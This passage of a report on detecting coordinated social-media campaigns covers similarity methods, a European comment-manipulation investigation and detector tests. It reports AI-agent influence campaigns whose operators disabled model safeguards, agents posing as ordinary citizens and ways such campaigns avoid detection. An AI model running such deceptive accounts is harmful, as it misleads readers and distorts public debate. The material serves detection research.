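All four accounts shared Post 1, so its weight is ln(4/4) = 0 and it has no effect. Two accounts shared Post 2, so its weight is ln(4/2) ≈ 0.69.

Next comes the similarity between each pair of accounts. Each account becomes a list of numbers, with the post's weight where it has a tick and zero elsewhere. For two lists a and b, the cosine similarity is

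similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 0 if the accounts have nothing that counts in common, and 1 if their lists have the same proportions. For A and B, the top of the fraction is 0.69² + 0.69² ≈ 0.96 and the bottom is about 1.02 × 0.98, so the similarity is 0.96.

| Pair | If every post counts equally | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| C–D | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| A–D | 0.71 | 0.28 |
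| A–C | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| B–D | 0.41 | 0 |
| B–C | 0.33 | 0 |

The last two steps are to drop weak links and see which accounts are still connected. With a cut-off of 0.5 and no weights, four links remain, and they connect all four accounts into one suspicious group. With the weights, only A and B are still linked. C and D looked almost as close as A and B, but only because they had both shared two popular posts.

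Accounts with few shares can produce misleading matches. Post 4 is the only post D shared that carries any weight, so another account that had shared only Posts 1 and 4 would match D perfectly because of one fairly popular post. In the White Helmets case, Pacheco and colleagues therefore excluded accounts with fewer than ten re-shares.

That case covered 11,669 accounts, and the method found groups on both sides, some re-sharing attacks on the White Helmets and others re-sharing support for them. But a rule that keeps the strongest 0.5 per cent of links will always keep some, even on a site with no campaigns. Pacheco and colleagues checked their clusters by hand and proposed a better test for future work, in which researchers would shuffle the ticks at random many times and keep only links too strong to arise by chance. Even that test could not distinguish coordination from agreement, since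 real people who agree with each other also share the same posts.

In threaded disputes, the comments an account replies to may be a more useful trace. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a toolkit by Graham and colleagues that can link accounts that reply to the same tweet, share the same link, or post identical or similar text.

### Real people who act together

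The largest group in the hashtag case was 404 accounts that posted calls for stricter gun laws on one day in October 2018. They had all used an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at President Trump whenever somebody died from gun violence. If the owners signed up because they wanted gun control, they were supporters who let an organiser write their messages. The procedure correctly detected that the posts had a common source, but it couldn't show whether anyone had been deceived.

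Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't reveal whether a group is honest or malicious, or whether its members are people or machines. They ran the accounts from three of the cases through software that scores how automated an account looks, and in two of the three, most of the coordinated accounts looked human. They also warn that share buttons on news sites put identical text into the posts of people who don't know each other.

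If campaign accounts are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged accounts are innocent. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 accounts in a debate work for a sponsor. At the rates for the American campaign, co-tweeting and co-retweeting would catch about 80 of them and roughly 1,000 ordinary users, so only about 7 per cent of the flagged accounts would work for the sponsor. In Schoch and colleagues' data, campaign accounts formed large connected clusters, while ordinary users formed small ones or none, so a moderator who starts with the large clusters will accuse fewer innocent people. But fans or activists who paste the same text can also form a large cluster.

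Schoch and colleagues expected genuine movements to look different from astroturfing because people copy their friends gradually and change the wording as they go. They tested this on #allesindenArm, a German campaign for Covid vaccination with no sign of a hidden sponsor. Its participants repeated each other no more than random users did. But this was a single campaign of personal messages about getting vaccinated. Activists who hand out a text for supporters to paste would look much more like a sponsor's workers.

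It therefore makes more sense to treat coordination as a matter of degree. Schoch and colleagues describe a spectrum from unrelated users to centrally directed campaigns, with grassroots movements in between. In the small example, the suspicious group similarly grows as the cut-off falls. It contains A and B at 0.5, adds D at 0.25, and includes everyone at 0.1. Nothing in the numbers marks one of these as the true group, so a platform that reports a cluster should also report how quickly it grows as the cut-off is lowered.

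*Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* describes campaigns that mix orchestrated activity with ordinary users' posts, reaching those users through shared hashtags and links. A user who comes to believe a campaign's message and shares it may end up in the same cluster as the campaign's accounts without any contact with the sponsor.

### Detectors outside their own data

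One way to reduce false alarms is to train a program on known campaigns to learn which patterns matter. Vargas and colleagues tried this in *On the detection of disinformation campaign activity with network analysis* (2020), which built on the South Korean work. According to Schoch and colleagues, such programs can outperform simple rules on data like their training data, because they use many details of those particular cases, but fail on other kinds of accounts.

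The choice of innocent accounts for comparison also matters. Vargas and colleagues used members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, academics, and a sample of random users. Schoch and colleagues object that none of these groups resembles the ordinary citizens a campaign imitates, who argue about a particular issue in a particular country. A politician's account is an especially odd example of independent behaviour because several staff members often write its posts.

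Campaigns also change their tactics. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* compared how often accounts in different campaigns shared the same link at nearly the same time. Chinese and Iranian accounts from 2019 did this barely more than the baseline. Chinese accounts from 2020 and Iranian ones from 2021 did it about as much as a Russian campaign from 2018, possibly because they had adopted the Russian approach. A detector that relied on shared links would have missed the earlier accounts. This doesn't contradict Schoch and colleagues' finding that nearly all campaigns repeat themselves, which was based on messages and re-shares. The change in link sharing does suggest checking several traces at once, as *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) does.

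Combining traces can also separate campaigns that a single trace would lump together. When Pacheco and colleagues added shared links to re-shares in the White Helmets data, they got separate clusters, which suggested independent efforts.

Researchers could compare detectors more easily if they knew for certain which accounts were fake, and one way to know is to buy the fakes. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, did this to test how well platforms resist manipulation. Instagram resisted least on advertisements, which had 340 per cent of the expected number of fake comments after 72 hours, compared with about 25 per cent on X and about 21 per cent on YouTube. Commercial fakes are probably cruder than a government's, so a detector that catches them could still miss a better-funded campaign.

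### Comments under European news

The best recent test of these ideas on public threads is a journalistic investigation, Eurovision News Spotlight's *Manufactured debate*, published in July 2026. European public broadcasters examined at least 17.5 million comments on their own Instagram and Facebook accounts, covering the year to March 2026. Iran attracted more coordinated inauthentic activity than any other topic.

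The clearest case was a group that supported the Iranian government. On 24 January, more than 200 accounts posted the same sentence, expressing hope that demonstrators would be harshly punished, in the comments of the German news programme Tagesschau. More than 190 of these comments arrived within one minute. In the journalists' network diagram, nearly every account was linked to every other. Many profiles were new, had posted little before and appeared to be in India, which fits a service that sells engagement. On 2 March, another group posted an identical call for violence in the comments of Tagesschau and another German programme, ZDFheute. The group's comments made up 153 of the 414 under one ZDFheute post.

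Timing revealed coordination in a campaign that blamed Thailand for its border conflict with Cambodia. About 100 accounts had been opened on the same day, and roughly 1,000 of 7,000 comments came less than five seconds apart. The Austrian broadcaster ORF followed more than 180 antisemitic accounts to other pages where they were commenting. There it found an influencer who had bought comments from a Turkish agency, but it did not find out who had paid for the antisemitic comments.

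The largest coordinated group supported Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, and left tens of thousands of comments. Most of the broadcasters judged that the majority of its accounts probably belonged to Iranians abroad who meant what they posted. Even so, the accounts used the same hashtags and often nearly the same text, which organisers had probably passed around in messaging apps. #DigitalBlackoutIran appeared under at least five broadcasters' posts with the same misspelling, a lower-case l in place of the capital I. Hardly anyone would make that mistake independently, so the hashtag must have spread by copying and pasting.

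A search for repeated text, whatever the timing, would have flagged many of the Pahlavi supporters. They coordinated and repeated a script, as a sponsor's workers would, but that doesn't make their opinions fake. Grassroots movements therefore won't always look like the German vaccination campaign. Tagesschau also found what looked like a second layer of bots inside the same movement, posting the words "King Reza Pahlavi" within minutes of each other. If a platform removed the whole cluster to get rid of the bots, it would also silence the real supporters.

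A combination of signs therefore distinguished the pro-government group from the diaspora. Real supporters also pasted texts, but the pro-government accounts did it almost simultaneously, often from new profiles with few earlier posts. Even so, the journalists could not establish who was behind any of the networks. Iran's internet was almost entirely shut down for much of January, which would have made it harder to run accounts from inside the country.

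DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign sows anti-Europe division in Moldova* (2025) traced a network of fake Facebook accounts, which had posted thousands of coordinated comments over several months, to a Telegram channel that served as the campaign's hub. Evidence that accounts took their instructions from one place is a stronger sign of coordination than any similarity between their comments, but it is usually not in the comment thread itself.

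### Campaigns run by agents

In September 2026, the New York Times reported on campaigns in which a sponsor handed the accounts over to AI agents. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) describes how groups in Iran, China and Israel built agents on Chinese models that anyone can download. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. In most cases, the people running the agents had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

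ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which reprints much of the article, describes the Iranian campaign in more detail. The campaign's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, spread memes and views hostile to the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers and were active in the first half of the year.

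The Iranian and Chinese campaigns were state-backed, according to US officials and security researchers, while two Israeli campaigns came from private companies. Intelligence agencies, technology companies and outside experts worked to identify the sponsors. Meta's August report mentioned Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI but gave no details. The officials also spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't check how investigators tied the accounts to their sponsors.

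One sponsor, IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, told the newspaper that it was doing defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models. According to The Jerusalem Post, citing the *NYT*, co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked. He said the agents left comments to boost engagement, without much success. A US official described thousands of accounts that responded to posts about Israel's coming election.

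One company, IntelEye, bought the accounts and set up the agents that ran them, so they were centrally directed, whatever the purpose. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, much as the Internet Research Agency had argued both sides in the United States. A search only for agents backing the same position would have missed half of them.

Other Iranian operations show how often sponsors have their accounts pose as locals. Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026) reported in August that Meta had exposed dozens of fake American accounts that used AI to make political posts and memes, possibly as part of the same campaign the newspaper described. Euronews' *How Iran-linked social media accounts faked Irish and Scottish profiles* (2026) covered a similar case in June. Journal du Net's *Ingérence numérique iranienne* (2026) reported that French authorities had found another in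 September 2025, a set of X accounts run from Iran to deepen political divisions in France.

Sponsors can also use AI for planning. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns.

The officials called the agent-run campaigns crude, which may be part of why they were discovered. Human workers got bored and repeated text, which gave them away. A sponsor can avoid this by having agents write every comment from scratch, but it still has to tell them whom to target and what to promote. Shared targets are therefore likely to remain a useful sign of central direction for longer than shared wording, though agents with no common sponsor can also end up in the same threads.

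## Telling like-minded agents from a directed campaign

To find hidden sponsors, investigators generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. This method relies on the fact that unconnected people rarely do the same thing at the same moment. Two strangers who paste the same sentence within a minute almost certainly got it from the same place. But two agents on the same model can write nearly the same comment within half an hour of each other because they share weights and a timer, even if their owners have never heard of each other.

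Conversely, a directed campaign can be mistaken for an independent crowd if the sponsor's agents write every comment from scratch, because the comments can then vary as much as a crowd's would. The similarity of comments is therefore a less reliable sign than it used to be of whether a sponsor is behind them.

### Campaigns planted in real data

To measure these mistakes, researchers need a campaign whose members they know. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) created one in *TeleTwin*. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the June war between Israel and Iran. They then added 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to the data, without posting anything on Telegram, and used a language model to write the messages. Each invented channel imitated the voice of a real one, mostly posted ordinary news, and sometimes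 pushed a made-up story, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor.

Of the five detectors tested, three looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting, and each worked only on campaigns that showed the pattern it looked for. A fourth compared wording and did somewhat better. The fifth compared meaning and could match an English post with its Russian translation.

Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the chance that the detector rates a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The meaning detector scored 1.00 on every loud campaign. On two quiet ones it scored 0.94 and 0.87, yet only 10 and 3 per cent of its ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. The rest were real channels that happened to resemble each other even more than the campaign's channels did.

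The errors also affected some groups of channels more than others. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the meaning detector to catch 80 per cent of the channels in the harder quiet campaign, it wrongly flagged 16.6 per cent of the real channels, including 30 per cent of those they labelled "alternative-geopolitics", 2 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The wording detector had a different bias, wrongly flagging 62.5 per cent of the Israeli channels during the war. There were only eight Israeli channels, so their percentages are rough. The channels most at risk of being wrongly flagged were those that relay the same news agencies or echo the same government, which is a human version of a shared starting point.

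The researchers then replaced 100 of the real channels with agents that reacted to real posts from 20 official channels. The agents and the campaign all used the same model, Qwen2.5-72B. The meaning detector's AUC fell to about 0.6 on a kind of campaign it had identified perfectly in the real data. To catch 80 per cent of the campaign's channels, it had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 innocent ones.

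The campaign was harder to find in the simulation mainly because the innocent agents appeared coordinated. The typical coordination score of channels outside the campaign was 0.14 in the real data and 6.1 in the simulation, about 40 times higher. The campaign's channels also posted more ordinary news than before, which made them harder to find but can't explain the higher scores of the other channels. A live thread would have a mixture of models, so the simulation is close to a worst case.

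Agents outside the campaign that read its posts also began to repeat its claims in their own words. In each of two runs with one type of campaign, 15 innocent channels did this, and the detector flagged 11 of them, compared with about half of the other innocent channels. When the campaign's posts never reached their feeds, none of these agents repeated its claims.

### What each signal can separate

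Regular posting is good evidence of a machine. As *Autoreflection* (2026) points out, a person is unlikely to post exactly every half hour, day and night, for a week. Irregular posting is much weaker evidence of a person, because ordinary interruptions or agents that post selectively can also cause it.

*Form Without Function* reports that 99 of the 100 most active agents still running on Moltbook near the end of its data collection acted at irregular intervals. Yet their typical gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest made 58,995 posts and comments with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could have prompted one by one. These figures include comments, while Li's timing test used only posts, but they are still a reason not to treat irregular timing as a sign of human control.

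Very fast reactions are more informative. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent was probably acting on its own if it responded to unexpected news faster than a person could write and send an instruction. A slow response doesn't show whether a person was directing the agent. A fast one makes live direction unlikely, but the agent could still be following a standing instruction to defend a certain company whenever it is in the news.

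Posting times can show that accounts are automated, and accounts that post within seconds of each other hundreds of times probably share a script. But timing can't distinguish twenty owners who each left an agent on the default timer from one owner running twenty agents.

Text similarity should be compared with a baseline from the same model. Suppose twenty comments in a thread have an average similarity of 0.85. The platform could ask the same model to respond to the opening post twenty times and measure how similar those responses are. If they also average 0.85, the model alone can explain the similarity. If they average 0.70, something else has made the comments more alike, but that could be a shared persona, copying or a sponsor's script. Low similarity doesn't rule out a directed campaign either, because a sponsor can vary its comments.

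To use this baseline, the platform has to know which model wrote the comments. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) tested whether the text reveals the model. They ran simulated social networks in which five models took turns playing personas based on real Moltbook agents. A program that looked only at words and short strings of letters identified the right model for 92 per cent of the 145,090 posts and comments, and for 90 per cent when it had never seen the persona before. Some habits were easy to spot, such as GLM-4's frequent use of "resonates deeply".

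The same approach identified the persona only 33 per cent of the time, although guessing among the 43 personas would have been right 2.3 per cent of the time. Roytburg and Ippolito also averaged each model's text for each persona and looked for the closest match. In 92 per cent of cases, the closest match was the same model playing a different persona. A platform that groups accounts by style would therefore mostly group them by model, and might mistake unrelated customers of one AI company for people working for one sponsor. The test covered five fairly small models that the program had already learned to recognise. A live site has many more models, and developers keep replacing them.

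*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that individual Moltbook authors were easier to identify by their style than people on Reddit. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the two are compatible, since an agent with its own subject and stock phrases is recognisable even if much of its style comes from the model. A style match might help a platform notice two accounts with the same persona. But many owners never change the default persona, so agents with different owners could match too.

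Shared logins, payment cards and verified owners are better evidence of common control. Normally only the platform and the companies that sell access to models can see this evidence. It can reveal a sponsor who runs all the accounts directly, but not a company that pays twenty real owners to change their agents' personas, because each account has its own owner and card. Common ownership isn't proof of deception, since one person can openly run five labelled agents.

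Outsiders can occasionally learn who runs an agent from what it posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues searched 370,737 Moltbook posts for text patterns and estimated that 26.8 per cent disclosed private information such as passwords, locations or the operator's identity. This method misclassifies some posts, and the operator of an agent that discloses nothing remains unknown.

Infrastructure means the network addresses, hosting companies and software that accounts use. A shared detail suggests a link between accounts when it is rare, as with shared posts in a co-action network. If twenty accounts connect through a private server that nobody else uses, somebody probably set them up together. If they all use OpenClaw and rent space from a large hosting company, that is little evidence of a link, because thousands of unrelated people do the same.

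Repeated support for the same accounts in unrelated disputes is the most promising sign of a directed campaign in the public record. A shared opinion can explain why ten agents all defend a rejected contributor, but it is a poor explanation if the same ten also defend that contributor in arguments about a software licence, a conference booking and a logo. Mukherjee and colleagues built a version of this test into their Moltbook data. They link two agents that take part in the same burst, and they label agents as suspicious only if the bursts span several targets or communities.

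Their formula for link strength gives too much weight to large bursts. Each shared burst adds the logarithm of one plus the burst's size, so meeting in a burst of 100 counts about 2.6 times as much as meeting in a burst of five. It should count less, because two agents can easily end up in the same large burst by chance.

Repetition can also mislead a platform that searches for it. Suppose that in each of five unrelated disputes, an ordinary agent has a 30 per cent chance of backing a particular account. The probability that it backs the account all five times is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. Doing so is therefore strong evidence against an agent the platform already suspected. But if 10,000 ordinary agents took part in all five disputes, about 24 would back the account every time by chance.

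Some accounts may also attract the same agents repeatedly because of how they write. In Roytburg and Ippolito's simulations, agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b received 1.42 times their fair share of comments, and agents on every model tended to favour posts by the gpt-oss-20b agents. A comment isn't necessarily support, but an observer who saw the same agents repeatedly comment on the same accounts' posts might suspect an alliance. If repeated support is deliberate, it could come either from a sponsor or from agents that learned to help each other.

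### Tests on accounts run by language models

Most recent detectors try to tell whether an account is a bot or a person, not whether a group of accounts is being directed. Katyal (2026), in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, compared two kinds of evidence on 2,432 older Twitter accounts, 43 per cent of them bots. Profile details such as the account's age and number of followers gave an AUC of 0.977, and text gave 0.830. Rewriting the bots' posts to look more human lowered the text detector's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785 on the accounts held back for testing, but did not affect the profile detector.

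The comparison was probably too easy. In Katyal's data, 46 per cent of the human accounts had a verified badge, compared with about 1 per cent of the bots. Twitter gave badges mostly to public figures in those years, so the detector was partly separating public figures from bots. Account age would also have helped little on Moltbook in its first month, when every account was new.

Text is becoming less useful for this purpose. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that larger models write posts that are harder to identify as machine-made. It warns that detectors with good results on Fox8-23, a common test set of bot accounts, may struggle with today's bots. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) argues that most existing methods have trouble telling accounts run by language models from real users.

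People do not detect bots reliably either. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment in which 225 participants shared a small social network with 80 bots. Four central programs ran 20 bots each and had learned by trial and error to spread a message without getting their accounts suspended. Detection was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Participants aged 35 and over scored 0.570 and younger ones 0.344. Native English speakers scored 0.516 and the others 0.153, perhaps because the native speakers knew more about the topics the bots promoted. Combining people's reports with software worked better than either alone.

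*Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Bot-Mod, a system that questions agents to infer their aims. Bot-Mod first uses an agent's post to estimate which of five aims it has: honest participation, hidden advertising, pushing a political agenda, extracting information or spam. It then asks the agent up to three questions. After each answer, a second model calculates how likely that answer would be for each aim, and Bot-Mod updates its estimate. This works better than asking a model whether the answer sounds honest, because an agent with a hidden aim can easily sound honest.

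On test data based on Moltbook, Bot-Mod had an F1 score of 0.736 on familiar kinds of cases and 0.684 on unfamiliar ones, which were 22 and 14 per cent better than the next best method. But it judges one agent at a time and looks for a concealed aim, not for a sponsor shared by several agents. An owner who sincerely believes that projects should accept AI contributors might write a persona that Bot-Mod would classify as pushing an agenda. An agent in a GitHub thread also doesn't have to answer a moderator's questions.

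Of these tests, only Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulation placed a campaign among many innocent agents running on the same model, and all five of their detectors failed there.

### A blind-replay test

A platform could measure the baseline directly. As an illustration, suppose twenty agents comment on a closed pull request and 18 of them support the contributor. The platform starts fresh copies of the agents, shows them only the opening post, and counts how many take the contributor's side. If each copy does so with probability p, the chance of at least 18 supporters among twenty independent agents is

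P = 190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰

The three terms are the chances of exactly 18, 19 and 20 supporters, and 190 is the number of ways to choose the two agents that disagree. If 75 per cent of the copies support the contributor unprompted, P is about 0.09, so the thread is unremarkable. If only 50 per cent do, P is about 0.0002, and something other than the opening post has probably influenced the agents. A sponsor could have done so, but so could the first few comments.

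The copies must be free to stay silent, because agents with nothing to say don't appear in the thread. If 60 of 100 copies stay silent, 30 support the contributor and 10 support the maintainers, the baseline for supporting the contributor is 75 per cent (30 of the 40 that commented), not 30 per cent.

The platform also needs many copies to estimate P precisely. If 30 out of 40 speaking copies support the contributor, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 88 per cent, and P anywhere from 0.006 to 0.56. With 750 out of 1,000, the range for P narrows to 0.06 to 0.14.

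The choice of persona matters even more. Suppose a sponsor has paid the owners to add a paragraph to their agents' personas. If the platform replays the agents with those personas, nearly all the copies will support the contributor, and the campaign will look innocent. It therefore makes sense to compare several replays:

| What happened in the thread | Opening post, default persona | Opening post, own persona | Comments visible, own persona |
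|---|---|---|---|
| The model leans towards the contributor | Nearly all support | Nearly all support | Nearly all support |
| Agents copied early comments | About half | About half | Nearly all support |
| A sponsor changed the personas | About half | Nearly all support | Nearly all support |
| A sponsor sent private messages | About half | About half | About half, unless the comments also sway them |

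The third row would look the same if the owners had independently written personas with that opinion. The table also omits tacit coordination, because agents that help each other may have favored the same side from the start. To detect it, the platform would have to compare their arguments. If copies that see only the opening post all complain about fairness, while copies that see the thread add whatever arguments it lacks, the agents are adjusting to each other.

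To run the full test, the platform needs to know each agent's exact model, settings, persona and saved notes, and what the agent had read before it commented. Most platforms know only what they displayed to the agent. They could estimate the model from the agent's writing style, but they cannot reconstruct private notes or a web search from last month.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) published the closest method in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. They had groups of five GPT-4o agents answer multiple-choice questions separately. When a group disagreed, each agent answered again, once without new information and once after seeing the other agents' answers. Without new information, the agents changed 37 per cent of their answers. When an agent kept its answer without new information, it switched to another agent's answer 29.3 per cent of the time after seeing the others' answers.

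Leaving out this control would greatly overstate how much the agents influenced each other. After the agents saw each other's choices, 46.9 per cent of answers changed, but 55 per cent of those had also changed when the agent reconsidered alone.

Using the wrong model for the baseline would badly distort the result. Without any outside influence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent. The wording of the instruction also affects the baseline. On another set of questions, the agent changed 8.8 per cent of its answers when the researchers simply asked again, and 16.7 per cent when they told it to reconsider.

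*Redundancy Is Not Independence* uses a similar control for longer discussions, comparing each one with a solo run in which an agent rereads only its own earlier text. Any change of position in the solo run must come from the model itself. Both methods require researchers to set up the agents. Nobody seems to have published a blind replay of a live public dispute.

### Why most flags could be wrong

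Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 agents are under central control, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the others. It flags 90 agents correctly and 495 wrongly, so only about 15 per cent of its flags are right.

Now suppose that many of the innocent agents run on the same model and resemble each other, which raises the false-alarm rate to 40 per cent. The detector still catches the same 90 agents, but it wrongly flags 3,960, so only about 2 per cent of its flags are right, compared with 1 per cent if it picked agents at random. The false-alarm rate was even higher in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's simulation, where more than half of the innocent channels were flagged.

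In general, if b is the share of agents under central control, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

With c fixed at 90 per cent, this gives:

| False-alarm rate | 10 in 10,000 centrally run | 100 in 10,000 | 1,000 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 91% |
| 5% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |

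*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) also arrives at 48 per cent correct flags for defences against AI impersonation, when 1 per cent of interactions are attacks and 1 per cent of harmless ones set off an alarm. It notes that a detector's AUC stays the same along each row of such a table, so a high AUC is weak evidence of how many flags are right. Nobody knows the true share of centrally run agents on a live site, so it makes sense to report results for a range of shares.

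It also suggests checking only high-stakes moments, when attacks are more likely. For example, a platform could examine agents in a thread that suddenly fills with new accounts instead of scanning the whole site.

A second test helps a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the platform applies another test with the same accuracy to the 585 agents from the first example. About 81 centrally run agents and 25 innocent ones remain flagged, so 77 per cent of the flags are right. But if the first test compares wording and the second compares meaning, both may flag the same innocent agents because those agents run on the same model. The second test then adds very little. Payment records complement a text-based test better, because unrelated operators whose agents use the same model have no reason to share a payment card.

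### Who can tell which explanation is right

Outsiders can show that agents agree more often than independent voices would. They can sometimes recognise copying, when a distinctive mistake appears in one comment and then in later ones, and they can catch crude central direction, as Li did with four accounts that followed each other around Moltbook seconds apart. They can't reliably tell whether agents agree because they share a starting point or because a careful sponsor is directing them, since both can leave the same public record.

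Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that this limit is permanent. Whatever an agent posts on its own, a private instruction could have produced the same post at the same time, so nobody can tell from one post whether the operator ordered it. This rules out certainty, but a post can still be evidence, because one explanation may be much more likely than the other even when both fit. A pattern across many posts can favour one explanation more strongly.

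The researchers also tested whether timing could show if agents were influencing each other or just behaving alike. They recorded when Moltbook agents mentioned tools and skills such as GitHub or trading, then shuffled the times of those mentions 1,000 times. Mentions of harmless skills, and of skills that could be used for good or harm, were more clustered in time than in the shuffled versions, but mentions of risky skills, such as software exploits, were not. The clustering doesn't prove that agents influenced each other, since similar prompts or a news story could also have caused it.

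The platform can identify copying much more easily because it has records of which comments each agent had loaded. If the agents that posted before seeing any comments were evenly split, and those that had loaded the thread nearly all took one side, copying is the likely explanation. Ownership records can also reveal central direction when one person runs all the accounts. They don't reveal a sponsor who works through real owners, or show whether agents that respond to each other are pursuing a shared goal.

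To tell like-minded agents from a directed campaign, somebody has to look at the agents' personas, notes and private messages, which operators hold. A note about leaving the speed argument to Rathbun would point to tacit coordination, and a paragraph that a company had paid for would point to central direction. Zerhoudi and colleagues say that disclosing agents' instructions could partly solve the problem. But operators can edit their files before handing them over, and nobody could verify the ones Rathbun's operator released.

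When operators rent a model over the internet, its developer can have an independent record, because it receives the persona and whatever part of the thread the agent has read. The developer could notice the same paid paragraph arriving from twenty customers, and could run a blind replay on the exact model. This would mean searching customers' private instructions, which many would object to, and it wouldn't work for models that people run on their own computers. The Iranian and Chinese campaigns used models that anyone can download, so the developers may have had no record of them.

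## What agent support does to readers and decisions, and what platforms can change

A platform that can't tell like-minded agents from a directed campaign still has to decide how much to worry about them. That depends on whether large numbers of agreeing votes and comments change what people think or what officials decide. If they do, some remedies work even when nobody knows who was behind them.

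### What one early vote does

*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on a live news site similar to Reddit. Over five months, the researchers took 101,281 comments, gave some an artificial up-vote or down-vote at random, and left the others alone. The random choice matters because good comments attract up-votes anyway.

According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment was 32 per cent more likely to rate it favourably if it had an artificial up-vote. Comments with one ended up with average ratings 25 per cent higher than the others. Artificial down-votes attracted some further down-votes, but other users added enough up-votes to cancel them out.

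At least part of the up-votes' effect came from changing users' opinions of the comment. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the same groups of users voted up more often than they otherwise would have, and that the team found little sign that the up-votes had drawn in a more generous kind of voter.

Ratings snowballed under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under IT, economics, fun or general news. A dispute over a pull request could resemble either group, since it looks technical but is often about fairness. The experiment also measured how people rated a comment, not whether they changed sides in a dispute. Still, Muchnik and colleagues tested the effect of the first vote, and an agent that wakes every half hour is well placed to cast it.

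### Whether people discount repetition

Twenty comments from one model are closer to one source repeated than to twenty sources. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people treat a repeated source differently from several separate ones. In their first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy and rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep improving. One group read four positive articles that each cited a different expert, plus a negative one. A second group read the same five articles, but all four positive ones cited the same expert. A third group read only one positive and one negative article.

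The second experiment replaced the journalists with students writing about a Swedish tax policy, because readers might assume that journalists had checked their expert's credentials. The third used the news articles again, but participants were first asked which sources they had seen, and then what they believed.

| Experiment | Extra agreement, four different sources | Extra agreement, one source repeated | Difference |
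|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 15 points | 13 points | 2 points |
| Student essays | 12 points | 11 points | 1 point |
| News articles, sources asked first | 14 points | 11 points | 3 points |

The extra agreement is relative to the group that read one article on each side. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. Forgetting the sources can't explain this, since people identified the ones they had seen well above chance.

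People may still discount repetition slightly. Pooling the three experiments gives a difference of about 2 points, with a plausible range from roughly −1 to 5. If readers had given the repeated source no extra credit, the difference would have been 12 to 15 points, which the data rule out.

People are better at telling true consensus from false when they are told that the sources are independent. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes experiments in which Saoirse Connor Desai and her team at the university reproduced the illusion, then told some readers that the different sources had used different data and methods. Those readers found the true consensus more convincing than the false one. The same happened with invented tweets about an election when it was clear that different pollsters had run separate polls. Even then,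 people gave the repeated poll some extra weight.

*How Convincing Is a Crowd?* moved the test to a mock social media site, where 78 Americans judged 60 real claims. Almost everyone shifted towards the consensus, and most took no notice of whether the posters had relied on the same sources. Consensus was also more persuasive on claims that probably have a true answer. If that carries over to code disputes, agents would sway readers more on whether a change makes the code faster than on whether projects should accept AI contributors. This is mildly reassuring, because people can check a claim about speed by running a benchmark.

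### When the crowd is made of AI

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The arguments were the same however many agents presented them. When three agents disagreed with a participant, the participant moved towards their view by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. When a single agent disagreed, the participant moved away from its view by an average of 0.16 points.

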